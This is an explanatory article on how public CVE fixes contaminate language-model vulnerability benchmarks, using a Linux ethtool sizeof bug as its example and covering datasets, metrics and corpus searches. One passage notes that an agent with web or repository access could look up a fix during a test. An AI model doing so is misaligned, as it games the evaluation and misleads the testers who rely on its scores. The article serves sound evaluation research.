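# Pretraining contamination by public CVE fixes in language-model vulnerability evaluations

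## From a public security fix to a benchmark question

Pretraining contamination occurs when a language model's initial training data contains test items or material that gives away their answers. It can affect almost any benchmark. Vulnerability detection benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell if code contains a security flaw, are especially susceptible because most of their items come from security fixes that were already public online.

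Researchers use public fixes because labeling them takes little extra work. Somebody who knew the code has already found and repaired the flaw, so the code before the repair is labeled vulnerable and the code after it is labeled patched. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, credit this shortcut with making much larger datasets of vulnerable code possible. Unfortunately, the answers to benchmark questions built this way are also public.

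### One missing asterisk

CVE-2025-37791 shows how this happens. A CVE is a numbered public record of one known software vulnerability, and this one concerns `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, a function in the Linux kernel that reads a status reply from a plug-in network module while the kernel updates the module's firmware. The function receives `rpl`, a pointer to the place in memory where the reply should go. The reply takes up one byte. The code, however, asked for `sizeof(rpl)` bytes, which in C means the size of the pointer itself, eight bytes on a 64-bit machine. The kernel therefore wrote seven bytes too many onto its own stack, and crashed. The repair adds one character, so that the code asks for the size of the thing the pointer points to:

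```
-	sizeof(rpl)
+	sizeof(*rpl)
```

The fix became public on 2 April 2025, when a colleague posted Ammepalli's *[PATCH net 1/2] ethtool* (2025) to the Linux networking mailing list. A revised version, Ammepalli's *[PATCH net v2] ethtool* (2025), followed on 9 April. It contains the faulty line, the corrected line, a two-sentence explanation of the error and a log of the resulting crash.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-37791* (2025), came out on 1 May. Its description repeats the explanation from the e-mail almost word for word, including the crash log. It also gives the file name, the commit that introduced the error (in Linux 6.11) and links to three fix commits (recorded code changes that repair a vulnerability). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its own entry, *CVE-2025-37791 Detail*, the same day, with the same text and the same three links,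 each tagged "Patch".

Turning such a record into data is largely mechanical. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) describes a tool that downloads every CVE record from the NVD and discards those without a link to a fix. It then copies each linked repository and uses the commit's identifier to extract the code before and after the change, down to individual functions. A database table stores each function with a true-or-false field that marks the version from before the fix. The 2021 tool follows links only to GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which accounted for more than 80% of the fixes in the NVD at the time. The links for CVE-2025-37791 lead to kernel.org, so that version of the tool would have missed it.

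Lu and Lagaisse (2025) did this by hand in *From Lab to Reality*, which prints this fix as an example. Their dataset, VentiVul, contains 263 vulnerable–patched pairs (the same function before and after its fix commit) from 200 CVEs in Linux and the Chromium browser. They label the earlier version vulnerable and the later one non-vulnerable, and link the two with a pair identifier. They also include the other functions in the same source files, which the fix did not change, and label them non-vulnerable, for a total of 13,326 functions.

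The end product is a row in a table. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "bigvul"*, which describes an unofficial copy of a popular dataset, lists columns for the function before the fix, the function after it, the label, the commit message and the project. A test uses one of the code columns as the question and the label as the answer. A model whose pretraining data included the file would have been trained on the question and answer together.

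A model's exposure to a test item can include the code, the fix, the advisory text or the labelled dataset row. These become public at different times, so whether the item was in the training data is several questions. For CVE-2025-37791, the vulnerable code came with Linux 6.11, the fix on 2 April 2025, the advisory on 1 May, and the labelled row only with VentiVul. To make exposure unlikely, Lu and Lagaisse accept CVEs disclosed from 1 May 2025 onward and test language models released before that date. This CVE just qualifies, although its fix had already been public for 29 days. That should do little harm with the models they chose, but it could mislead someone who reuses the item on a newer model and relies on the date in the CVE record. The same problem can arise with other bugs, as Bhandari and colleagues mention research on fix commits that can reveal a vulnerability before its CVE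 is published.

### Five datasets that recur

Most published tests draw on a handful of collections. *Devign* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the oldest of those in common use. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Big-Vul. CVEfixes came next and has kept growing. The release page for version 1.0.8, *CVEfixes* (2024), lists more than twice as many CVEs as the original paper. *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseVul, and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul.

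| Dataset | Source of the fixes | Years covered | Size | Non-vulnerable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Commits in Linux, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg, chosen by keyword and then by hand | Not stated | 27,652 vulnerable and 31,313 non-vulnerable functions | Functions changed by commits that reviewers judged not to fix a vulnerability |
| Big-Vul | CVE records linked to 348 GitHub projects | 2002–2019 | 3,754 vulnerabilities; 11,823 vulnerable functions by Chen and colleagues' count | Patched versions and unchanged functions |
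| CVEfixes | NVD records with links to public repositories | 2002 to June 2021; version 1.0.8 runs to July 2024 | 5,365 CVEs and 50,322 functions at first; 11,873 CVEs in version 1.0.8 | Patched versions of the changed functions |
| DiverseVul | Security issues on Snyk and Red Hat's Bugzilla, 797 projects | Not stated | 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions | Patched versions and unchanged functions from the same files |
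| PrimeVul | Merger of Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar set, CrossVul | Inherited from those four | 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions; 5,480 pairs | Patched versions and unchanged functions from the same commits |

Unlike the others, Devign does not start from CVE records. Four security researchers spent about 600 hours sorting commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not. The vulnerable and non-vulnerable examples are all functions as they stood before the commit. A Devign test item may therefore have no CVE number for a model to have memorized, and the non-vulnerable examples are not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones.

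Dataset sizes need some care because the same name can refer to different sets of functions. The Devign team released data for only two of its four projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. Chen and colleagues count 26,037 functions in that release, while Lu and Lagaisse count 27,318. For Big-Vul, Chen and colleagues give 264,919 functions and Lu and Lagaisse give 188,636, while the copy on Hugging Face has 217,007 rows. A score "on Big-Vul" therefore means little unless the tester says which copy was used. The DiverseVul paper gives 330,492 as the number of non-vulnerable functions in its text, but as the number of all functions in one of its tables.

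PrimeVul is mostly a cleaned selection from older datasets, made to reduce wrong labels and duplicates. Ding and colleagues label a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by a security commit, if the NVD description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. This improves the labels but doesn't reduce exposure, because the functions were already public in their original repositories and in the datasets that PrimeVul merges. They also split PrimeVul by commit date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, so that a detector isn't trained on later commits than those it is tested on. This split does not ensure that the test items postdate any language model's training cutoff, though a reader who sees "chronological split" can easily assume that it does.

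The datasets' age also matters. Big-Vul stops in 2019, so any model with a training cutoff in the 2020s could have been trained on every fix in it. Even the 2024 release of CVEfixes ends more than eight months before anyone posted the missing asterisk.

### How models take the test

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing or next pieces of text and code in a very large collection, often scraped from the web. The training cutoff is a stated date, and the collection should contain nothing newer.

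A tester usually gets a verdict on a function in one of two ways. The first is prompting, in which the tester gives a model an instruction and the code, without first training the model on the vulnerability dataset. The second is fine-tuning, in which the tester trains a model further on labelled functions until it works as a classifier. A fine-tuned detector can also be contaminated, because it usually starts from a pretrained language model, though a smaller one.

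Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector that Chen and colleagues trained had a precision of 51.8% and a recall of 43.3%, which gives an F1 of 47.2%. Nearly half of the functions it flagged were not vulnerable, and it missed more than half of the vulnerable ones.

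A model can get a respectable F1 score without being able to tell vulnerable code from patched code. If a test consists of vulnerable–patched pairs and the model answers "vulnerable" every time, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50%, and its F1 is 67%. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it classifies both versions correctly, is zero. Ding and colleagues introduced this measure with PrimeVul, whose pairs share at least 80% of their text. They also record whether a model fails by calling both versions vulnerable, calling both benign, or getting the two the wrong way round. GPT-4, with two worked examples in its prompt, got 5% of pairs right, compared with 23% for random guessing, and called both versions vulnerable in 72% of pairs. GPT-4 is an old model, but its results show a failure that an F1 score alone would have hidden.

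For `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, pair accuracy asks whether a model can tell `sizeof(rpl)` from `sizeof(*rpl)` and say which of the two is the bug.

### Two problems that look similar

People often use "leakage" for several different faults, and the remedies differ.

Duplicates between a detector's training set and its test set are a separate problem from pretraining contamination. If the same function appears in both the training and test sets of CVEfixes, a fine-tuned detector can score well by matching text. Ding and colleagues found such copies for up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in the datasets they checked. The tester has both sets and can compare them and delete the overlap. Deleting it does not remove pretraining contamination, which involves a collection that the tester usually does not have and often cannot inspect.

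The other problem arises with agents, which are language models that can run tools and take several steps on their own. An agent with web access could search for `ethtool_cmis_module_poll` and find Ammepalli's e-mail. One with a full copy of the Linux repository could read the fix in the version history. Either agent would be looking up the answer during the test, which it could do even if its training data contained nothing about the bug. The tester can prevent this by cutting off network access and removing the later history from the repository, but neither step helps if the model already learned the fix during training.

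### When researchers noticed

Researchers raised this concern soon after they began using language models for this task. Chen and colleagues warned in the limitations section of their 2023 paper that pretraining data might include blog articles or patches about vulnerabilities in their test set. They wrote that contamination could affect their results "in ways that we cannot measure".

Chen and colleagues tried to reason about whether pretraining had contaminated their results. Six of their models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, were pretrained on code but not on other text or code changes, so their pretraining data might have included the test functions without indicating which were vulnerable. Even that is doubtful for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, since Chen and colleagues note elsewhere that their pretraining data had no C or C++. The remaining language models were pretrained on ordinary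 text, which could have included an article describing a flaw. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was very rare and pointed out that those models did relatively poorly anyway.

That argument was fair for the small models of the time, but it does not apply to current general models, which train on prose and code together. For CVE-2025-37791, the same e-mail contains both the code change and its explanation.

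*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how common the problem became. Fifteen researchers reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. They judged data leakage present in 15 papers, partly present in 5 and likely present in 27, which together make up 47 of the 72, or about 65%. A later passage in the paper gives 57%, but the counts support the higher figure. Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the issue, including one of the 27 judged likely to have leakage.

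The 65% includes cases the reviewers classed as "likely", meaning they had no direct evidence. Without those cases, the figure drops to 20 of 72 papers, or 28%. In the reviewers' example, a test set was publicly available before the training cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data, so its inclusion is plausible from timing and accessibility alone. This shows that the model could have been exposed to the test set, but not that it stored any of it or scored higher as a result.

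The category is also wider than pretraining contamination. Evertz and colleagues count any case where training or fine-tuning used data that would not be available in practice, or where training data may have included test data. Some of the 47 papers may therefore have had overlap that a tester can find and delete. Only 15 of the 72 papers were about vulnerability detection; others dealt with jailbreaks, fuzzing or generating secure code. The review supports the claim that researchers often ran tests open to leakage and seldom said so, but it gives no contamination rate for vulnerability benchmarks.

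Dataset makers have been slow to respond. Nong and colleagues, who examined 111 papers on vulnerability data in detail, found in 2026 that 49 of the 90 datasets to which the question applied did not address leakage between training and test data. They also note that contamination from pretraining is often hard to measure directly because developers do not disclose what they trained on, a difficulty Chen and colleagues ran into three years earlier.

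## How earlier exposure could change a model's verdict

The faulty version of `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()` was public from Linux 6.11 onward, months before anyone noticed the missing asterisk. If a model was trained on kernel source from that period, its training data could have included the exact text of a future test item, with nothing marking it as vulnerable.

A function can appear in a model's training data without the model learning its label. Faulty code can be as predictable to a model as correct code. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) reports that simple buggy statements were as predictable as their patches to Codex, an early code model from OpenAI.

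A model can also see a function in training without memorizing it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared open models with earlier or closely related versions that had not been through the same final training data, giving both versions the opening of a function from that data. The exposed model reproduced the logic of 0.3–3.4% of the functions in reworded code where the other model failed, and a further 0.3–1.0% almost verbatim. Some of the comparison models had already been trained on part of the code, which would lower these figures. Recognizing a function may also require less memorization than reproducing it. Still, the method detected no memorization of most functions the exposed models had seen, which fits the low "memorization advantage" (the gap in performance between seen and unseen data) that Djiré, Barr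 and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, report for CVEfixes.

### Four kinds of exposure

If a model does retain something from its training data, how useful that is depends on which material the data included. The entries below are inferred from what each kind of material contains, not from experiments that isolate each kind.

| What the model met | Yes/no verdict | Locating the flaw | Writing the repair |
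|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code alone | Familiarity, but no label | Could show where a patched version differs, but not which is wrong | Nothing, and it may favor repeating the fault |
| Patched code alone | A hint, if the model treats departures from familiar text as suspicious | Could point to the changed line | Could supply the whole repair |
| Fix or advisory | The answer, if the model remembers which version is which | The exact line from a fix; often only a file or function from an advisory | The repair from a fix; at best a description from an advisory |
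| Dataset row with its label | The answer for that exact text | Nothing from the label, but possibly a lot from other columns | The repair, if the row includes the patched version |

Exposure to patched code alone could help a model find the original flaw. Suppose a model has memorized only the corrected `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, which contains `sizeof(*rpl)`. If a tester shows it the faulty version, it will assign a low probability to `sizeof(rpl)` in that position. It could then point to the right line and restore the asterisk, even if its training data never mentioned that the function had a security flaw. A model that had memorized only the faulty version might instead flag the patched code, because it would assign a low probability to `sizeof(*rpl)`.

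A fix or advisory shows which version of a function is vulnerable, which the code alone does not, but this helps only if the model remembers enough of it. The model might remember only that the function once had a CVE, which is true of both versions. Memory for individual advisories also seems fragile. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) describes a test with 500 CVEs in which models given information about the wrong CVE often accepted it and reasoned from it. The models may have had the correct knowledge but deferred to the prompt, and in other work at least one model has named a function's CVE from memory.

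The dataset row is the most direct exposure because it contains the label the tester will use for scoring, even when that label is wrong. Wrong labels are common. Ding and colleagues, drawing partly on checks by Chen and colleagues, estimate that 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable in Big-Vul really are vulnerable, compared with 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul. A model that understands the code should disagree with many of these labels, so a prompted model that agrees with them may have learned the dataset. Agreement is weaker evidence that a fine-tuned detector was exposed to the test row, because the detector could have learned the same labeling patterns from its training rows.

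### Which version a corpus is likely to hold

A stored patched version should help a model more than a stored vulnerable one, so it matters which version the pretraining data contains. For most commercial models, only the developer can check. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training language models, gives some idea of which versions such data contains.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training dataset whose source-code portion came from an archive dated September 2023. That portion includes only the latest revision of each GitHub repository's main branch. If a project had fixed a bug before the archive last captured its repository, that repository would therefore contribute only the patched version. Vulnerable versions would have to come from elsewhere, such as outdated forks, abandoned projects or copies of the file in other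 repositories.

Many vulnerable file versions remain in The Stack, a collection of code used for pretraining, even after deduplication. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced the collection's files through the version history of nearly all public repositories. Even in the smallest, most heavily deduplicated edition, they found 19,944 files with a newer version whose commit message mentioned a CVE fix. These covered 6,947 CVEs. The method misses fixes whose commit messages don't mention a CVE, and it can count files that the commit changed for reasons unrelated to the fix. More importantly, the study didn't count patched copies, so it can't give the ratio of vulnerable to patched copies.

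Copying helps to explain why old versions last so long. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of developers copying files between projects. The copied sources were out of date by a median of 155 days, and more than a third were out of date by over a year. Where copies carried known vulnerabilities, adoption of the original project's fix ranged from 47% to 84%. PointCloudLibrary kept a vulnerable piece of the compression library zlib for nearly nine years.

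The balance between patched and vulnerable copies in a training corpus probably varies from bug to bug. A corpus of latest revisions should mostly hold the patched version of a function that exists only in one well-maintained project, but if hundreds of projects have bundled a library, vulnerable copies could outnumber patched ones. Deduplication could also affect the balance, because two files that differ by one asterisk are near-duplicates, and a process that removes near-duplicates may keep only one of them, possibly the vulnerable one. This is all inference, and a corpus that included full version histories would look different.

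Lozhkov and colleagues also included GitHub pull requests in The Stack v2. These are proposals to merge a code change, and they came with their review discussions and identifiers for the code before and after. A security fix made through a pull request could therefore appear with both versions linked. Labeled rows are less likely to have come in with the source code, because the filters removed JSON files longer than 512 lines and any file longer than 100,000 lines. The collection also excludes code under copyleft licenses, which should rule out the Linux kernel, but Jahanshahi and Mockus found about 286,000 files in the smallest edition that originated in projects with restrictive licenses.

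Another approach is to see whether models write the vulnerable code or the fix. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, gave Copilot 153 files from Big-Vul, each cut off just before the vulnerable line. Copilot wrote the vulnerable code, or something close to it, in 51 cases and the fix in 39. Its share of fixes rose from 16% for CVEs published in 2017 to 41% for those from 2019, although the older fixes had had longer to spread. This does not fit well with the simple idea that more exposure to a fix makes a model more likely to recall it, but the yearly groups were small. Asare and colleagues could not inspect the training data and found no definitive evidence of memorization.

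Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on 546 ordinary Java bugs, most of them unrelated to CVE records. GPT-4o's next line exactly matched the buggy line in 27.8% of cases and the fixed line in 27.7%. Both versions may be in its training data, but the matches could also be guesses, since a single line of code is often easy to guess and GPT-4o also matched 33.5% of comparable lines with no bug history. Neither study gives the ratio of buggy to fixed code in a training corpus, but given both results, it is unsafe to assume that models mainly remember the patched version.

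### How recall can raise one score and lower another

The effect of earlier exposure depends on what the model remembers. As a hypothetical baseline, suppose a model has no skill and independently calls each function vulnerable with probability 0.5. It classifies both functions in a vulnerable–patched pair correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so its expected pair accuracy is 25%.

Now suppose it recalls the actual fix for 20% of pairs. It gets all of those right and guesses on the rest:

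pair accuracy = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%

Suppose instead that, for the same 20%, it recalls only that the function once had a CVE. It flags both versions, so it gets none of those pairs right:

pair accuracy = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

The model's recall on vulnerable functions still rises from 0.5 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same increase as when it remembered the fix.

What happens to F1 depends on the other functions in the test. Take 100 pairs and add 1,800 unrelated non-vulnerable functions, so that 5% of the test is vulnerable, close to the proportion in Big-Vul. F1 can also be written as:

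F1 = 2 × vulnerable functions flagged / (all vulnerable functions + all alarms)

Without recall, the model flags 50 vulnerable functions, 50 patched versions and 900 unrelated functions, so its F1 is 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. If it recalls only the CVEs, it flags 60 vulnerable functions, 60 patched versions and the same 900 unrelated functions, and its F1 rises to 120 / (100 + 1,020), or 10.7%.

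| | No recall | Recalls the fix for 20% of pairs | Recalls only a CVE for 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Patched versions flagged | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| F1 on the pairs alone | 50.0% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| F1 with 1,800 unrelated functions | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.7% |

F1 would rise from any starting score below one, because ten more correct alarms and ten more false ones add 20 to both its numerator and its denominator. The same exposure can therefore inflate F1 while lowering pair accuracy. F1 also differs very little between a model that has memorized the repair and one that has memorized only the CVE, because the test contains so many unrelated functions.

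The F1 scores in this example are very low because the model flags half of the unrelated functions. If it flagged only 5% of them, F1 would rise from 34.5% to 38.7% if the model remembered the CVE, and to 41.4% if it remembered the fix. A more important assumption is that the model links what it remembers to the right function. DiverseVul and PrimeVul take many of their negatives from the same files or commits as the vulnerable functions, so a model that remembered only that a file had a CVE might flag those negatives too. If it did this for 20% of the unrelated functions in the first version of the example, F1 would be 9.2%, and almost all of the gain would disappear.

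### Reading the four pair outcomes

The four outcomes that Ding and colleagues record for pairs can hint at what a model has remembered.

| Outcome | Verdict on vulnerable version | Verdict on patched version | Recall that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | Vulnerable | Benign | The fix, or labels stored precisely enough to separate the versions |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Only that the function had a CVE |
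| Both benign (P-B) | Benign | Benign | Both versions as familiar code, if the model treats familiar code as safe |
| Reversed (P-R) | Benign | Vulnerable | Only the vulnerable version, if the model treats familiar code as safe |

In the example, all four outcomes start at 25%. If the model recalls the fix, P-C rises to 40%. If it recalls only the CVE, P-V rises to 40% instead. In either case, the other three outcomes fall to 20% each.

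P-C minus P-R equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of patched versions flagged. It measures how well a model separates the two versions, regardless of how readily it flags code in general. The difference is 20 points when the model recalls the fix and zero when it recalls only the CVE.

GPT-4 often called both versions vulnerable, and its P-C exceeded its P-R by only 3.4 points. This resembles CVE recall, but a model that flags most code would produce the same pattern. When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, P-V fell from 72% to 54%, although its training data had not changed. GPT-3.5, given two worked examples and the same pairs, called both versions benign 77.8% of the time. The prompt and the model's general tendency to favor one verdict clearly have a large effect. The two versions are also so alike that a model will tend to give them the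 same verdict even if it has seen neither.

Fine-tuning can also make a model flag both vulnerable functions and their patched versions. In *The Semantic Trap*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated normal ones. Before this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, flagged 1.4% of vulnerable functions and 0.7% of patched versions. Afterwards, it flagged 97.1% and 94.1%. Its pretraining data was the same both times, so the change came from the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues think the models learned which kinds of function tend to be vulnerable, such as those that copy memory, without learning to recognize the flaw.

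That model scored an F1 of 83.7% when the negatives were unrelated functions. When the negatives were patched versions of the vulnerable functions, its F1 was 71.4%, about what it would have scored by flagging everything. A copy fine-tuned on vulnerable and patched versions had a lower F1 on the same test, 67.6%, but separated the two versions by 12.8 points instead of 3.0.

A tester who sees a high P-V share can check for a general tendency to flag by adding functions of similar length and purpose that have no known CVE. If the model flags those just as often, memorization isn't needed to explain the high share.

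## Finding out what a model could have seen

A model can't have learned a fix in pretraining if the fix was still private when the developer collected the data. For each test item, the tester should first record when the vulnerable code, the fix, the CVE record and the labeled dataset became public, then compare those dates with the training cutoff of every model tested.

### A table of dates

Here is the table for the missing asterisk in `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, with three hypothetical cutoffs.

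| What became public | Date | Cutoff 31 December 2024 | Cutoff 15 April 2025 | Cutoff 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code, in Linux 6.11 | September 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Fix, first posted to a mailing list | 2 April 2025 | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| CVE record | 1 May 2025 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Labeled row, in VentiVul | Later in 2025 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

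The April cutoff is most likely to mislead a tester because it falls in the 29 days between the fix and the CVE record. Such gaps can be much longer, since a project may fix a bug without realizing it is a security flaw, and someone may request a CVE number only years later.

A dataset's release date can mislead even more, because its contents may have been public long before. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, point out that SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs published in 2023, includes fixes from as early as 2017. Codegen-multi, an older model with a 2022 cutoff, still assigned high probabilities to the fixed files.

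Taking dates from individual commits is safer than relying on a description of the dataset. CVEfixes' makers give 2002 as its first year, while *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021) gives 1999 for what appears to be the same release. Git, the system that most projects use to track changes, records when the author wrote a change and when somebody applied it, but neither date is necessarily when the public could first read it. The tester should therefore look for the earliest public trace, which may be an e-mail or a bug report.

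A model can also have several cutoffs. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on source code from an archive dated 6 September 2023, Stack Overflow questions as of 14 September and Wikipedia text as of 20 March. The copy of any one repository could be older than the archive's date, because the archive revisits repositories only periodically.

"Possible" in the table means only that the dates allow exposure. Whether it is likely depends on how the developer collected the data.

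### How code gets into training data

Web crawls are one way a model could have seen a public CVE fix. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly publishes large collections of web pages, and many developers train on filtered versions of them. A crawl can pick up advisories, blog posts, mailing-list archives and web pages that display code.

Developers can also copy repositories directly. The Stack v3, the latest version of the open code collection, comes from a crawl of GitHub. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the crawler downloaded each repository's default branch at its most recent commit, with a cutoff of 7 August 2025. It took no version history, issues or pull requests, and it skipped forks with fewer than five stars. A model trained only on this collection could have learned the vulnerable or the patched version of a function, but it would rarely have seen the two side by side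 with an explanation.

A third source is an archive such as Software Heritage, which supplied the source code for The Stack v2. *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (2019) describes an archive of more than five billion unique files and one billion commits, linked so that a user can follow a file through its history. The Stack v2 took only the latest revisions, but another developer could take all of them, including the code from before and after every recorded fix.

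The fourth route is collections of issues, pull requests and commits, which often contain the explanation as well as the code. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. They dropped any that nobody had approved or merged, and kept at most 100 from a repository with more than 1,000. If a large project had 5,000 usable pull requests, a particular security fix would have had about a 2% chance of being included. The ethtool fix wouldn't have been in the pull request data, because its author sent it to a mailing list.

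Vulnerability fixes can also reach a model through research papers, a route that is easy to overlook. Papers on vulnerability detection often print a flaw next to its repair, and the two larger StarCoder2 models trained on the source text of arXiv papers. The smallest StarCoder2 model did not train on that text, so even models with the same name and release date can differ in exposure.

Developers sometimes remove known test questions from their training data, but vulnerability testers can't assume that theirs were removed. Lozhkov and colleagues filtered out material from five benchmarks, all of which test programming or mathematics, so this step would not have removed a copy of Big-Vul.

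### What developers disclose

Evertz and colleagues compiled what the developers of ten well-known models had said about their training data. Four of the ten show how much these statements vary, with StarCoder2 added for comparison.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Filtered Common Crawl, a set of web pages called WebText2, two book collections and Wikipedia | Search the named crawls, without knowing which pages survived filtering |
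| Codex (2021) | GPT-3's data plus 159 GB of GitHub code from May 2020 | Compare dates, but not look up files |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Two trillion tokens of public online text, with no breakdown by source | Compare dates only |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Licensed, created and publicly available data, with no breakdown | Compare dates only |
| StarCoder2 (2024) | Identifiers for the individual source files | Look up individual files |

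The compilation stops at 2023, so it is of little help with the models that people test now. Evertz and colleagues expected the situation to improve under the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the latest date of data collection, the names of large public datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of internet domains by volume. The requirement has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

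A tester should therefore look for this summary when auditing a new model. If it names The Stack v2, the tester can search that dataset. If it lists github.com among the scraped domains, the training data probably included repository code, but the tester still can't tell whether it included a particular file.

### Searching an open corpus

When the training data is public, a tester can search it for the test items. This works best if the test set is cleaned first. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) compared seven vulnerability datasets after removing spaces, tabs and line breaks, and found that 54% of the pairs in CVEfixes were repeats, which would make a single match count several times. In Big-Vul, 94% of the remaining pairs had identical code before and after the fix, probably because the dataset stores unchanged functions in both columns. A search can't show which version of such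 a function a model saw, because both versions are the same.

The next step is to normalize the code so that differences in layout don't hide a match. When removing duplicates from PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues stripped the whitespace from each function and computed its MD5 hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text and almost always different otherwise. A tester can do the same with functions extracted from the corpus. Repeating the comparison with comments removed is also useful, since some copies will have lost them.

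Looking up whole files takes less work, because large corpora often come with a hash for each file. The tester retrieves the versions from just before and just after the fix and looks up both. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced files in The Stack v2 through their Git identifiers, which are SHA-1 hashes of the file's contents and a short header that includes its size. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also uses SHA-1 but leaves out the header. An identifier copied from Git therefore won't match the same file there, so the tester has to compute a new hash from the contents alone.

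Exact hashes miss a file if a single character has changed. To find near-duplicates, a tester can break each text into tokens, such as names and symbols, and measure how many the two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct elements in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the elements are adjacent pairs of tokens, the faulty expression `sizeof(rpl)` contains three: `sizeof (`, `( rpl` and `rpl )`. The corrected `sizeof(*rpl)` contains four: `sizeof (`, `( *`, `* rpl` and `rpl )`. The expressions share two of the five distinct pairs, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4.

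In a whole function, the same change barely lowers the similarity. Suppose the faulty version has 200 distinct pairs, and the pairs affected by the asterisk occur nowhere else in it. The two versions then share 199 pairs out of 202, a similarity of 0.985. A common threshold for near-duplicates is 0.7, so the search would treat them as the same function. If the software discards punctuation before comparing, the similarity is exactly 1. Researchers therefore need to compare every near-match directly at the changed line to find out which version the corpus holds.

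A search by Jaccard similarity can miss a function that sits unchanged inside a much larger file. If the function has 200 distinct pairs and the file has 2,000, their similarity is only 0.1, and the search misses the match. The tester should either extract the functions first or measure containment, which is the share of the function's pairs that also occur in the file. Containment is 100% in this example.

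Comparing every item with every file is slow, so most searches use MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short signatures. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups similar signatures so that the software only has to check likely matches.

Finding the code does not establish whether the corpus also contains the fix or the label. Those need their own searches.

| Material | What to search for | Where to look |
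|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | The file before the fix, and the function alone | Source files, including copies in other projects |
| Patched code | The file after the fix, and the function alone | Source files, including copies in other projects |
| Fix | The commit identifier, the commit message, or the removed and added lines together | Pull requests, commit collections and mailing-list pages |
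| Advisory | The CVE number, or a distinctive sentence from the description | Issues, web pages and research papers |
| Labeled row | The dataset's name and column names, or the function next to its label | Data files and repositories that contain copies of benchmarks |

The full edition of The Stack v3 keeps near-duplicate files, gives each group of them an identifier, and lists every repository that contains a given file. A tester could use it to count vulnerable and patched copies of a function on public GitHub as of August 2025, at least among files that passed the license filter. The smaller training edition keeps one file from each group, taken from the repository with the most stars. That repository will often be the original project, so the file kept is more likely to be the patched version.

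The search has to cover the exact edition the developer used. The file lists of the smallest and full editions of The Stack v2 overlapped by only 26%, although Jahanshahi and Mockus had expected the full edition to contain every file in the smallest. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* also reports that a bug made The Stack v2's deduplication discard more files than intended.

### What searches have found

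No published study appears to measure how much of PrimeVul, or of the complete Big-Vul or CVEfixes, is in an open training corpus. The closest is *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), which searched the training data of StarCoder, StarCoder2's predecessor, for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. One of these benchmarks was a set of about 1,930 vulnerability repairs drawn from Big-Vul and CVEfixes.

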